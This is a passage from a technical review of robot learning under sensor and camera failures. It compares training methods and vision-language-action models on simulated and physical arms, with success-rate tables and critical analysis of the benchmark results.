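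In simulation, Peri and colleagues also tried to keep an ordinary Cassie policy working by predicting each missing reading from the previous ten states. The predictions were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps, but the error rose sharply at around 15 to 20 steps. The robot then began struggling to balance, and it fell within about 250 steps. Small errors had probably led it into postures for which the predictor had little training data. Using a longer history or an LSTM barely helped. Asadi and colleagues had described the same growth of error.

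Masked training avoids that chain because it gives the policy a zero and a flag marking the reading as missing, instead of an invented value. The policy learns an action that works for the range of positions the joint might be in.

The approach assumes that something else has detected the fault. Peri and colleagues also never dropped readings from the motors' joints, which the low-level controller needs. The extra computation was modest for the larger tasks. Training Cassie took about 70 hours with or without the method, while training for cube picking rose from 13 hours to 20.

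### Three cameras in training, one in use

In *Merging and Disentangling Views in Visual Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Almuzairee, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) designed a method called Merge And Disentangle to learn from all of several cameras and still produce a policy that works when only one is left. The method takes colour images and a short list of readings from the robot as input.

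Every camera's image goes through the same encoder f, and the network adds up the results:

M = V₁ + V₂ + V₃, where Vᵢ = f(oᵢ)

M has the same length as any single V, so the rest of the network can take either. Unlike Sensor Dropout, the method does not rescale the features when cameras are missing, so the sum is smaller. Almuzairee and colleagues regard this as useful because it indicates how many views the network is receiving. When all cameras worked, agents learned about as well with concatenation or several kinds of attention as with summing, so the researchers chose summing mainly because it suits missing views.

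The agent has an actor and a critic. During training, the critic learns to estimate values from the merged features and from each camera alone, but both estimates aim at the same target:

y = r + γ Q(M′, a′)

critic loss = w (Q(M, a) − y)² + (1 − w) × average over i of (Q(Vᵢ, a) − y)²

M′ is the merged view at the next step and a′ is the next action. The actor likewise practises with each camera alone, while the critic judges its actions using all the cameras:

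actor loss = −w Q(M, π(M)) − (1 − w) × average over i of Q(M, π(Vᵢ))

The weight w is normally 0.8. The single-camera features help to train the network but never provide its training targets. Bohez and colleagues had used a frozen copy with full input to provide the targets, and Miki and colleagues had used a teacher with perfect terrain data. Merge And Disentangle needs no second stage because the same network produces the full-view and partial-view features at the same time.

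### Results for each camera alone

Almuzairee and colleagues tested agents on 15 tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill3, two collections of simulated tabletop tasks such as hammering, assembling parts and pushing a cube. One camera was on the robot arm and two stood beside the table. Each agent trained with all three cameras and then worked with all three or just one.

Merge And Disentangle averaged a 64.7 per cent success rate across those four conditions on Meta-World, compared with 34.0 per cent for the best of three rival methods. On ManiSkill3, the figures were 80.2 and 43.5 per cent.

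The results for individual cameras are more telling, because they include agents that had trained with only that camera:

| Camera in use | Merge And Disentangle, compared with an agent trained on that camera alone |
|---|---|
| On the arm | About equal |
| First camera beside the table | Better |
| Second camera beside the table | Better |

Agents trained with three cameras and then left with one did at least as well as agents trained with that camera alone, so training with more cameras no longer hurt single-camera performance. The extra views seem to have helped the network learn useful features that it could then recognise from a single view. The agents trained with three cameras may also have done better partly because they learned faster, since training was fixed at 1 million steps on Meta-World and half a million on ManiSkill3. The single-camera agents might catch up with longer training.

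One competing method relied heavily on the arm camera and did badly without it. Another, by Dunion and Albrecht, worked with any one camera but learned slowly, apparently because it trained on one randomly chosen view at a time and never used all of them together.

The method also worked with useless cameras. When Almuzairee and colleagues turned two of the three away from the task throughout training, it succeeded 63 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for an agent with only the camera facing the task. They also trained it with colour and depth images from one viewpoint, then removed the colour. It learned the depth-only task faster than an agent trained on depth alone.

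### Is it better than dropping cameras at random?

Almuzairee and colleagues did not test their method against random subsets of cameras. The closest comparison is their ablation study on five hard Meta-World tasks, which again reports averages over all cameras together and each camera alone.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method, w = 0.8 | 56.0% |
| Full method, w = 0.95 | 55.5% |
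| Full method, w = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| Merged features only (w = 1) | 26.1% |
| Single-camera features only | 15.8% |
| Both kinds of features, without the special loss | 13.8% |

The method in the last row is the closest to simply dropping cameras during training. Its network trained on both merged and single-camera features, but without the requirement that targets come from full-view estimates. It did worse than an agent that never trained on single-camera features.

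Yet random dropping from the start worked for Peri and colleagues on very similar manipulation tasks, so it does not always cause problems. Whether it does may depend on how the algorithm forms its targets or on how often the full input appears. Settling this would require training the same algorithm with both methods on the same tasks.

The results suggest that a policy may need little training with missing cameras. With w at 0.95, each camera alone accounted for under 2 per cent of the loss, and the average was almost unchanged. Removing that training entirely cut the average by more than half.

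Merge And Disentangle trains only on all the cameras together and on each camera alone, a drawback that training on random subsets would avoid. With three cameras, it covers four of the seven possible combinations, and with five, it covers six of 31. Almuzairee and colleagues tested five cameras and again found a large lead, but they report results only for all the cameras or one. A policy that handles three views and one view may well handle two, but the experiments did not test this.

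The targets also use the merged view at the next step, so the critic estimates each action's value as if every camera will come back immediately. This is reasonable for a brief dropout but too optimistic for a permanent failure. In that case, the best action may be to move the arm so that the remaining camera can see the object, and the targets undervalue such moves.

Like Sensor Dropout, the method relies on the software to leave out a failed camera. In these tests, no agent received a black image that had not been flagged as a camera failure, and none ran on a physical robot.

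### Leaving readings out or marking the gap

Given the success of Peri's Transformer, attention may handle gaps in sensor input better than a recurrent network does. Two studies of walking robots compared the two directly, using joint and body readings instead of images.

In *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a Transformer 735 separate entries, made up of 49 readings from each of the last 15 time steps, and randomly deleted at least half of them during training. Peri and colleagues had found training too unstable when joint sensors had separate entries, but their policy learned from rewards, which is harder than copying a teacher that has already learned to walk, as this policy did.

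The table shows total reward on a simulated robot, on a scale where 1 is roughly the teacher's level:

| Policy | Smooth slope, nothing missing | Smooth slope, half missing | Climbing stairs, nothing missing | Climbing stairs, half missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, missing entries deleted | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Recurrent network | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Transformer, missing entries replaced by a placeholder | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

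The third row shows the risk of training with too many gaps. This policy walked well on the slope with half its input missing but collapsed when nothing was missing, because it had trained on input full of placeholders and complete input was unfamiliar. The version that deleted missing entries avoided this problem, even though it had also trained with half its readings missing.

Losing half the entries is also less severe than a broken sensor, which would remove all 15 copies of a reading at once. If the mask picks entries independently, the chance that all 15 copies of a given reading are missing is about 1 in 33,000, so the policy nearly always has a recent value for every joint.

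### Which memory coped with failing sensors

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared more kinds of memory and trained their policies from rewards, using PPO. The agents controlled four simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Each agent received positions and speeds. Some agents trained with all sensors working, and others trained with the flagged failures of single sensors and groups of sensors described earlier.

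The agents differed in how they used past observations. One had no memory. Some had a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward, or a state-space model, which does the same but updates the state by simpler, mostly linear rules. Others used Transformers, including a plain one that kept a window of recent observations and could attend directly to any of them.

When every sensor worked, the agent without memory was often the best, since a single observation contained nearly everything it needed. When sensors failed, the plain Transformer had the highest median score on all four bodies. The recurrent and state-space agents did poorly, only occasionally scoring slightly higher than the agent without memory. Two more elaborate Transformers also did poorly, so attention alone was not enough to handle failing sensors.

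Vogt-Lowell and colleagues argue that recurrent designs rely on a regular stream of input, and a gap can disturb the state they carry forward. The plain Transformer can skip the gap and use the last real reading. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the 2024 walking results. But the failures in these tests typically lasted about one step, so the last real reading was almost always very recent. A short stack of observations with flags might have done just as well, but the comparison did not include one.

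Training details could also have favoured the plain Transformer, the winner. It used ordinary dropout inside the network, while the recurrent and state-space agents did not. All the agents trained for only a million steps with the same PPO settings, and recurrent agents can be hard to tune, as Wisniewski and colleagues found in their maze.

Besides the ceiling on expected loss described earlier, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues prove a limit on how bad an unlucky run can be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

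loss ≤ μ + C × min( √(2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ), 1 / (1 − γ) )

Here μ is the expected loss. C is the largest loss possible in one step if every sensor drops out, so it grows with the size of the readings and with how sharply the policy reacts to them. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the state of the robot and its sensors no longer depends on their initial state. Long outages make τ larger.

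In words, a policy is safer if its actions change only slightly when readings are missing, if its sensors usually work, and if failures are short. The second term inside the brackets, 1 / (1 − γ), is a cap that corresponds to losing everything at every step forever.

With γ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the extra loss in an unlucky run is about 24 C when the mixing time τ is 1 step, and it reaches the cap of 100 C when τ is about 9 steps. A camera whose outages last 20 decisions on average, like the one in the earlier example, has a mixing time of 14 steps by itself. For such a camera, the bound is therefore no lower than the worst possible loss.

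The proof also applies only to policies that act on current readings, so it gives no reason to expect the Transformer to win and no guarantee for agents that rely on memory during an outage.

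## 2026: robots that lose a camera in the middle of a task

In 2026 several groups cut off the cameras of physical robot arms while the arms were working. Vision-language-action models controlled these arms. They are large pretrained networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), engineers generally train these models by imitation, on recordings of people steering a robot. Some have used reinforcement learning for later fine-tuning.

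The experiments therefore test how much a second camera helps when the first one fails, not reinforcement learning itself. A reinforcement learning agent could respond differently to a blackout, because it makes thousands of mistakes in training and is rewarded for recovering from them. An imitation model has trained mostly on competent demonstrations, so it may have no useful response once a fault has led the arm somewhere no demonstrator took it.

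### One camera black or frozen

Suh and colleagues tested two models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, on a simulated arm. A scene camera views the whole table, and a wrist camera moves with the gripper. In each test, one camera went black or froze at the start of the episode and stayed that way, while the other kept working. The models received no signal that a camera had failed.

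The researchers trained each model once with proprioception (here the gripper's position and angle, and the positions of its two fingers) and once without. The table gives success rates over 450 episodes per condition on tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

| Model | All working | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
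| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the wrist camera failed, the models rarely finished the task, even though the scene camera still showed both the object and the gripper. In a separate test that suggests why, Suh and colleagues shifted the target by 3 centimetres in only one camera's image and measured how far the planned movement changed towards the new position. With the gripper within 6 centimetres of the target, π0.5 made 87 per cent of the full correction when only the wrist image showed the shift, and 3 per cent when only the scene image did. At 24 to 40 centimetres, the figures were 61 and 38 per cent. The model had learned to use the scene camera for the approach and to largely ignore it near the object.

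Under the condition derived for the two-view Doom agent, a second view improves reliability against faults that last a whole episode only if the two one-view scores add up to more than 1. Assuming an untrained model never succeeds, the scores add up to 0.45 for π0.5 with proprioception (0.31 with only the wrist camera and 0.14 with only the scene camera) and 0.65 for GR00T. An arm that could do these tasks as well with one camera as these models do with two would therefore be more reliable than either model.

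### Why an old picture can do more harm than none

A frozen image still gives the policy a specific position to act on, but the error in that position grows as the arm moves. In a simplified example, a policy moves the gripper a tenth of the apparent distance to the object at each step. With live images, the gripper slows down as it approaches the object. If the image freezes, the apparent distance stays the same, so the gripper keeps moving at the same speed, reaches the object after ten steps and does not stop.

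The commands that Suh and colleagues recorded fit this account. They compared the direction of each movement with the direction chosen under intact input, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With a frozen wrist camera, both models with proprioception scored 0.99 or more in the first second, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds π0.5 scored −0.10 and GR00T 0.07. With a black wrist camera, they still scored 0.74 and 0.76 in that later period.

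The order of severity also depended on when the fault began. In one set of LIBERO tasks, Suh and colleagues waited until the gripper had closed:

| Model with proprioception | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66.0% | 6.7% | 77.3% | 69.3% |
| GR00T | 72.7% | 9.3% | 58.0% | 26.0% |

By then the arm had finished the part of the task that relied most on the wrist camera, and a frozen scene camera became the worst fault. The frozen image presumably still showed the arm at the pick-up point while the arm was supposed to be moving to the destination.

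*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), another benchmark built on LIBERO, independently tests six models. Three are "world-action models", which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as to choose actions. All six succeeded in 92 to 99 per cent of episodes with intact input. "Missing" in the table covers several ways of removing a view, including replacing it with a constant image or a copy of the other view. "Stale" covers delays and replayed footage as well as freezes.

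| Model | Wrist missing | Wrist stale | Scene missing | Scene stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15% | 11% | 43% | 37% |
| π0 | 8% | 21% | 49% | 33% |
| π0.5 | 2% | 20% | 43% | 21% |
| FastWAM | 1% | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| LingBot-VA | 1% | 13% | 41% | 56% |
| LaWAM | 35% | 23% | 1% | 10% |

Here a missing wrist view was worse than a stale one for four of the six models, including π0.5. Suh and colleagues found the reverse, but the two results are compatible because the short delay used here is much milder than their permanent freeze. Still, a frozen view is not always worse than a black one. The wrist camera is not always the more important one either, since LaWAM relied mainly on the scene view.

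### What joint readings restore

Proprioception roughly tripled π0.5's success rate under a scene blackout, from 9.1 to 28.9 per cent, but barely changed it when the wrist camera froze. Suh and colleagues erased only selected things from one camera's image to find out what visual information proprioception was replacing.

| Erased from the image | π0.5 without proprioception | π0.5 with | GR00T without | GR00T with |
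|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and gripper palm, scene camera | 18.7% | 63.3% | 44.0% | 74.0% |
| All objects, wrist camera | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The readings gave the models the gripper's position, which a picture of the arm would otherwise have shown, but not the object's position. ANYmal could check the ground with its legs, but a gripper doesn't touch the object until the robot has found it.

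The readings become more useful once the gripper is holding something. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7 per cent of episodes without proprioception and 4.0 per cent with it. For GR00T the rates were 42.7 and 6.7 per cent. The finger positions may explain the improvement, since fingers stop further apart when they close on an object than when they close on nothing. However, each version of each model comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation in training.

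### Equal failure, unequal damage

GR00T without proprioception failed in all 150 episodes of one task set when its wrist camera was black from the start, and in all 150 when the camera was frozen. But a joint exceeded its speed limit in 18 per cent of episodes with the black camera and 90 per cent with the frozen one. The simulator recorded a contact force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in none of the episodes with the black camera and a third of those with the frozen one. Every episode ran to the time limit, so longer episodes do not explain the difference in contacts.

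The same pattern appeared in π0.5 with proprioception. When the wrist camera's image was frozen, the robot touched things other than its target in 19.5 per cent of time steps, compared with 1.4 per cent when the image was black. It pushed another object out of place in 42.7 per cent of episodes with the frozen image and 5.3 per cent with the black one.

This is partly because the models tended to command smaller movements when a camera went black. Like the Cranfield robots that stopped in the dark, they were not designed to do this as a precaution.

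The ranking of the two faults reverses for dropped objects. Without proprioception, both models dropped the object in 6.7 per cent of episodes when the wrist camera froze after the grasp, far less often than when it went black. With proprioception, the difference between the faults was small enough to be due to chance. A frozen camera is therefore the greater concern for people near the arm, but not for fragile objects it is carrying, where a black camera is more worrying.

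### Ten trials at a time on real arms

Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a small physical robot arm, a WidowX, which had to put a block in a bowl. They trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations and ran ten trials per condition, with faults present from the start.

| Input | Successes with proprioception |
|---|---|
| All working | 10 of 10 |
| Scene camera black | 9 of 10 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5 of 10 |
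| Wrist camera black | 0 of 10 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0 of 10 |

The arm again could not do the task without the wrist camera. The scene-camera results, nine against five, were in the same order as in simulation, but with ten trials each, a difference that size could easily be chance. Without proprioception, the arm failed all ten trials under each scene-camera fault. That difference is too large to be chance, although each version was again trained only once.

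In two of the nine successful trials with the scene camera blacked out, the arm touched something it should not have. Proprioception produced no successes when the wrist camera was blacked out, but it still kept the joints further from their limits. The typical closest approach to a limit was 0.167 radians (nearly 10 degrees) with proprioception and 0.007 radians (less than half a degree) without it.

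The physical trials in *LIBERO-VPro* used a larger arm, a Franka Research 3, and had different results. With both cameras working, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials of each of two tasks. With the scene camera black, it succeeded in none of the ten trials on one task and one of the ten on the other. LaWAM's successes fell from eight to none on both tasks. π0.5 therefore nearly always succeeded with a black scene camera on one arm and almost never on another. Camera placement, the tasks and the training data all differed, and any of them could be responsible, so tolerance for losing a camera evidently has to be measured on each robot.

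Delay was less harmful in some cases. When the Franka's scene image lagged by one planning cycle, π0.5 still succeeded in all ten trials of a short box-moving task, but in only two of ten trials of a pick-and-place task.

### Remedies that also increased contact

The most direct remedy is to train the model with some inputs missing. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with one camera blacked out in 20 per cent of the training samples, and tested it on one LIBERO task set. The table shows the average result for any training recipe they ran twice.

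| Blackouts in training | All working | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera | 94.7% | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either, half as often each | 94.3% | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

Retraining with a modest number of black frames almost removed the harm from a scene blackout without reducing clean performance. In the last row, the two one-camera scores, as shares of the clean score, add up to 1.63, compared with 0.46 before the retraining. The new sum is well above the threshold of 1, so the model no longer needed both cameras together, and each could nearly substitute for the other.

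The protection applied only to the camera that had gone black in training, and it carried over only partly to frozen images. GR00T trained on wrist blackouts still failed every episode with a frozen wrist camera in the same task set. In a short training run, Suh and colleagues mixed in old images and told the model which camera was out of date. Success with a frozen wrist camera rose from 1 episode in 50 to 5 in 50, which is too small a change to rule out chance.

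They also examined what the training had changed. Retrained models paid more attention to the working camera, but forcing an ordinary model to divide its attention in the same proportions raised its success under a scene blackout only from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent. Copying the retrained language-and-vision backbone into the ordinary model raised success from 22.7 to 90.0 per cent, while copying only the part that generates actions had little effect. The robustness therefore seems to come mostly from how the model interprets its input.

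A second remedy requires no retraining. When the software detects a black or repeated image, it replaces that image's features with the average features of many normal images from the same camera. Under a scene blackout, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the arm displaced another object from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent. Suh and colleagues suggest that the model treats the average as a real observation and moves with more confidence than its information justifies. When the wrist camera went black around the time of the grasp, the replacement cut success from 76.7 to 50.7 per cent.

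Blackout training had a milder version of this side effect. Without proprioception, training on wrist blackouts raised success under that fault from 0 to 56 per cent, but it also raised unwanted contact from 0.4 to 3.5 per cent of time steps. Some of that increase came from the arm moving at all, since an idle arm doesn't touch anything. But the rate with both cameras working was 2.3 per cent, so the retrained arm was somewhat clumsier than normal.

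The second remedy's detector flags an image if every pixel is exactly zero or if the image is identical to the previous one. That works for a simulated fault or a driver that fills in zeros. A hand over a real lens would usually produce a dark, noisy image, which neither check would catch.

### Timing the loss to the policy's own progress

A blackout two seconds into a task tests a fast policy differently from a slow one, because the fast policy may already be holding the object. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, by a team at the University of Sydney, presents MAIL-Bench, which corrects for this difference. MAIL-Bench uses 18 kitchen tasks in the simulator RoboCasa365, with 50 fixed scenes per task.

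The policy first attempts every scene with all cameras working. If it succeeds, the software records how long it took, restores the starting state and runs the scene again, cutting off a group of cameras after 30, 45 or 60 per cent of that time. The group is either the wrist camera, the two cameras on the robot's base, or all three, and it stays off for the rest of the run. Unlike the faults in Suh and colleagues' tests, the loss is flagged, and the benchmark supplies no substitute image.

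Scenes that the policy could not solve in the first place do not count against its robustness. For each of the nine combinations of camera group and timing, the benchmark calculates

M = scenes still solved after the loss / scenes solved with all cameras

and combines the results, task by task, with the clean success rate H:

score = (H + M₁ + M₂ + … + M₉) / 10

This separates robustness from skill, which none of the Animal-AI results could do. The combined score still has to be interpreted with care, because skill makes up only a tenth of it. A policy that solved 10 per cent of scenes, and still solved all of those with a camera missing, would score 0.91. One that solved 90 per cent, and still solved half of those with a camera missing, would score 0.54, although it would solve more than four times as many scenes without the camera.

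### MINT: train for the gap, then fill it briefly

The same team's remedy, MINT, has a training stage and a prediction stage. In the first, the team trained existing versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 (an older model than the one Suh and colleagues used) for 30,000 more steps. All cameras worked in 60 per cent of the training cases. The wrist camera was missing in 17 per cent, the base cameras in another 17 per cent, and all vision in 6 per cent. Most of these losses were permanent and began between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through the episode, much like the losses in the test.

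As in Peri and colleagues' masked training, the network gives a missing camera no weight and divides the camera's former weight among the remaining inputs.

The second stage supplies a predicted picture while the prediction seems trustworthy. If the robot loses its wrist camera or all vision, the software estimates the motion between the last two frames and extends it. If the robot loses its base cameras, a world model predicts their views from the robot's actions and the live wrist image.

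Predictions of this kind do not stay good for long. In *LIBERO-VPro*, LingBot-VA received one real observation and after that only its own predicted frames. Its success fell from 97.0 to 53.8 per cent overall, and from 98 to 22 per cent on the longest tasks. MINT therefore runs several checks on each prediction:

c_now = c_before × (1 if every check passes, otherwise 0)

The policy uses the prediction while c is 1. Because c starts at 1 and stays at 0 once it reaches 0, a single failed check makes the policy go back to treating the camera as missing for the rest of the episode.

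In one check, the software compares the world model's prediction of the wrist view with the actual wrist view, which the robot can still observe. If the predicted wrist view is wrong, the predicted base views probably are too. A correct wrist prediction doesn't guarantee that the base views are correct, since an object outside the wrist camera's view could have moved without affecting the comparison.

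The world model's predictions are also limited to 64 time steps, or 3.2 seconds. With GR00T, the model generated an average of 7.35 of the eight permitted blocks of images each time the base cameras were lost, so the limit apparently ended more predictions than the checks did. The tasks allow between 22 and 52 seconds, so for most of a long outage the robot depends on what it learned in the first stage.

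### How much each part of MINT contributed

The table gives clean success, the share of solved scenes that each policy kept (averaged over the three timings), and the combined score.

| Policy | All working | Wrist lost | Base cameras lost | All vision lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 45.0% | 27.0% | 31.3% | 8.7% | 0.246 |
| GR00T N1.5 with MINT | 54.4% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 25.3% | 0.462 |
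| π0.5 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 39.4% | 10.0% | 0.257 |
| π0.5 with MINT | 46.3% | 28.2% | 53.0% | 19.6% | 0.349 |

Losing the single wrist camera hurt both original models more than losing both base cameras. MINT improved GR00T's performance under every kind of camera loss, and roughly doubled the performance it retained without its wrist camera.

The Sydney team suggest that the higher clean success shows a benefit of learning from partial views. Their own control experiment points to a duller explanation. They gave GR00T the same amount of extra training on the same data, with no cameras missing:

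| Version of GR00T N1.5 | All working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.450 | 0.246 |
| Ordinary extra training, with prediction | 0.532 | 0.351 |
| Missing-view training, no prediction | 0.540 | 0.438 |
| MINT (missing-view training and prediction) | 0.544 | 0.462 |

Ordinary training raised clean success to 0.532, almost as high as MINT's 0.544. Nearly all of that gain therefore came from more practice.

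Extra training alone does not explain the robustness gain. Training with missing views, the only difference between MINT and the second row, added 0.111 points to the score. Using predictions, the only difference between MINT and the third row, added 0.024. Predicted images helped most when the base cameras failed early, raising the share of scenes kept from 40.5 to 50.4 per cent. They made no clear difference when those cameras failed at 60 per cent. The remaining 0.105, between the original model and the second row, combines the effects of extra training and prediction. The original model also ran on a different planning schedule.

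The evidence for π0.5 is weaker. Its total gain of 0.091 is smaller than GR00T's gain from ordinary training plus prediction, and the team did not run that control for π0.5. Its results without the wrist camera were also uneven. The share of scenes kept fell by 1.0 percentage point when the camera was lost at 30 per cent, but rose by 5.6 points at 45 per cent and 11.0 points at 60 per cent. Only the 11.0-point rise is statistically distinguishable from zero.

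Even that 11.0-point gain depends partly on a single scene, because every task counts equally in the average, however few scenes the policy solved. With MINT, π0.5 solved one of the 50 scenes in a kitchen-navigation task and solved it again after losing the wrist camera at 60 per cent, so it scored 100 per cent for the task. The original π0.5 had solved none and scored 0. That scene accounts for 5.6 points of the gain. A small sample also counted against MINT on another task, closing a toaster oven, where the original model had solved only two scenes and solved both again after losing the camera.

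The team also trained GR00T with MINT on 203 demonstrations of four tabletop tasks and ran it on a physical robot, an AgiBot G2. In ten trials per task and condition, it did better than the ordinary model under every kind of camera loss and no worse with all cameras working. In one trial, the head camera cut out while the robot was putting a cube in a drawer. The world model supplied the missing view, and the robot finished placing the cube and closed the drawer.

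### Dropping the input the policy relies on most

Shikada and colleagues propose choosing which input to drop according to what the policy currently depends on. Their Targeted Modality Dropout treats all the cameras as one type of input, with the written instruction and the robot's motor currents as the other two. During training, it measures each type's share of the network's attention:

pₘ = attention to input type m / attention to all inputs

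At each step, the method removes the type with the largest share from some of the training samples. The proportion rises to 60 per cent and returns to zero before training ends, so that the policy finishes on complete input. A second mechanism rewards an even division of attention:

loss = imitation error − λH(p)

H is the entropy of the three shares, and λ is a small weight.

The test used a real two-armed robot. Each time the policy planned its next group of movements, there was a 10 per cent chance that it received no images from any of its three cameras. These common-cause failures were brief, but no spare camera could help during them. The table shows successes out of five trials. Shikada and colleagues did not test the randomly dropped version with vision loss, because it did so badly even when it received all its images.

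| Task | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, intact | Targeted, vision loss | Random, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

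Losing just a tenth of its planning images ruined the ordinary policy's performance. Whenever a plan made without images took effect, its commands jumped by about three times the usual amount, compared with 2.3 times for the targeted policy. The targeted policy's totals are encouraging, but five trials per task are too few to judge any single task, and vision loss can't really have made the plug easier to pull out. The targeted policy also never closed the zipper, which the ordinary one did three times. Shikada and colleagues think weaker reliance on vision might hurt precise grasping, but they have no direct evidence.

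The reason random dropping failed is less clear than it appears from the comparison. Too little vision in training is probably not the reason, because random dropping removed the images less often than the targeted method did. At the peak rate, it removed them from about 20 per cent of samples (a third of 60 per cent), compared with about 31 per cent for the targeted method, which chose vision about half the time. But random dropping removed the instruction far more often, from 20 per cent of samples compared with 3 per cent for the targeted method.

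The random version also lacked the entropy term, which may explain much of the difference. That term alone had brought vision's share of attention to 0.37 before any dropping began, and the share was also 0.37 at the end of training. In the random version, it ended at 0.95. Testing a policy trained with the entropy term and no dropping, or with both the term and random dropping, would show which mechanism matters. Suh and colleagues blacked out cameras at random without harming clean performance, so random removal is not harmful in itself.

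### Replaying a similar demonstration

*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, June 2026) describes a method that limits the effect of damaged input by making little use of the input. The system keeps a library of demonstrations, finds those that best match the start of a new task, and uses their recorded actions. If a camera is missing, it first fills in that camera's features from similar demonstrations. It uses reinforcement learning only to train the networks that rank the demonstrations. The reward depends on choosing a good match, and the robot never learns from the results of its own movements.

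With one of two cameras missing, the method succeeded in 44 to 73 per cent of simulated LIBERO episodes, depending on the tasks and which camera was missing. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 29.5 per cent at most. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia give no success rates with both cameras working, so the drop in success rate from losing one is unknown.

The replay is open-loop, meaning that the robot chooses its whole sequence of actions from the first observation and does not look again. A camera failure partway through would therefore not affect its actions, but the robot also could not respond if the object rolled away.
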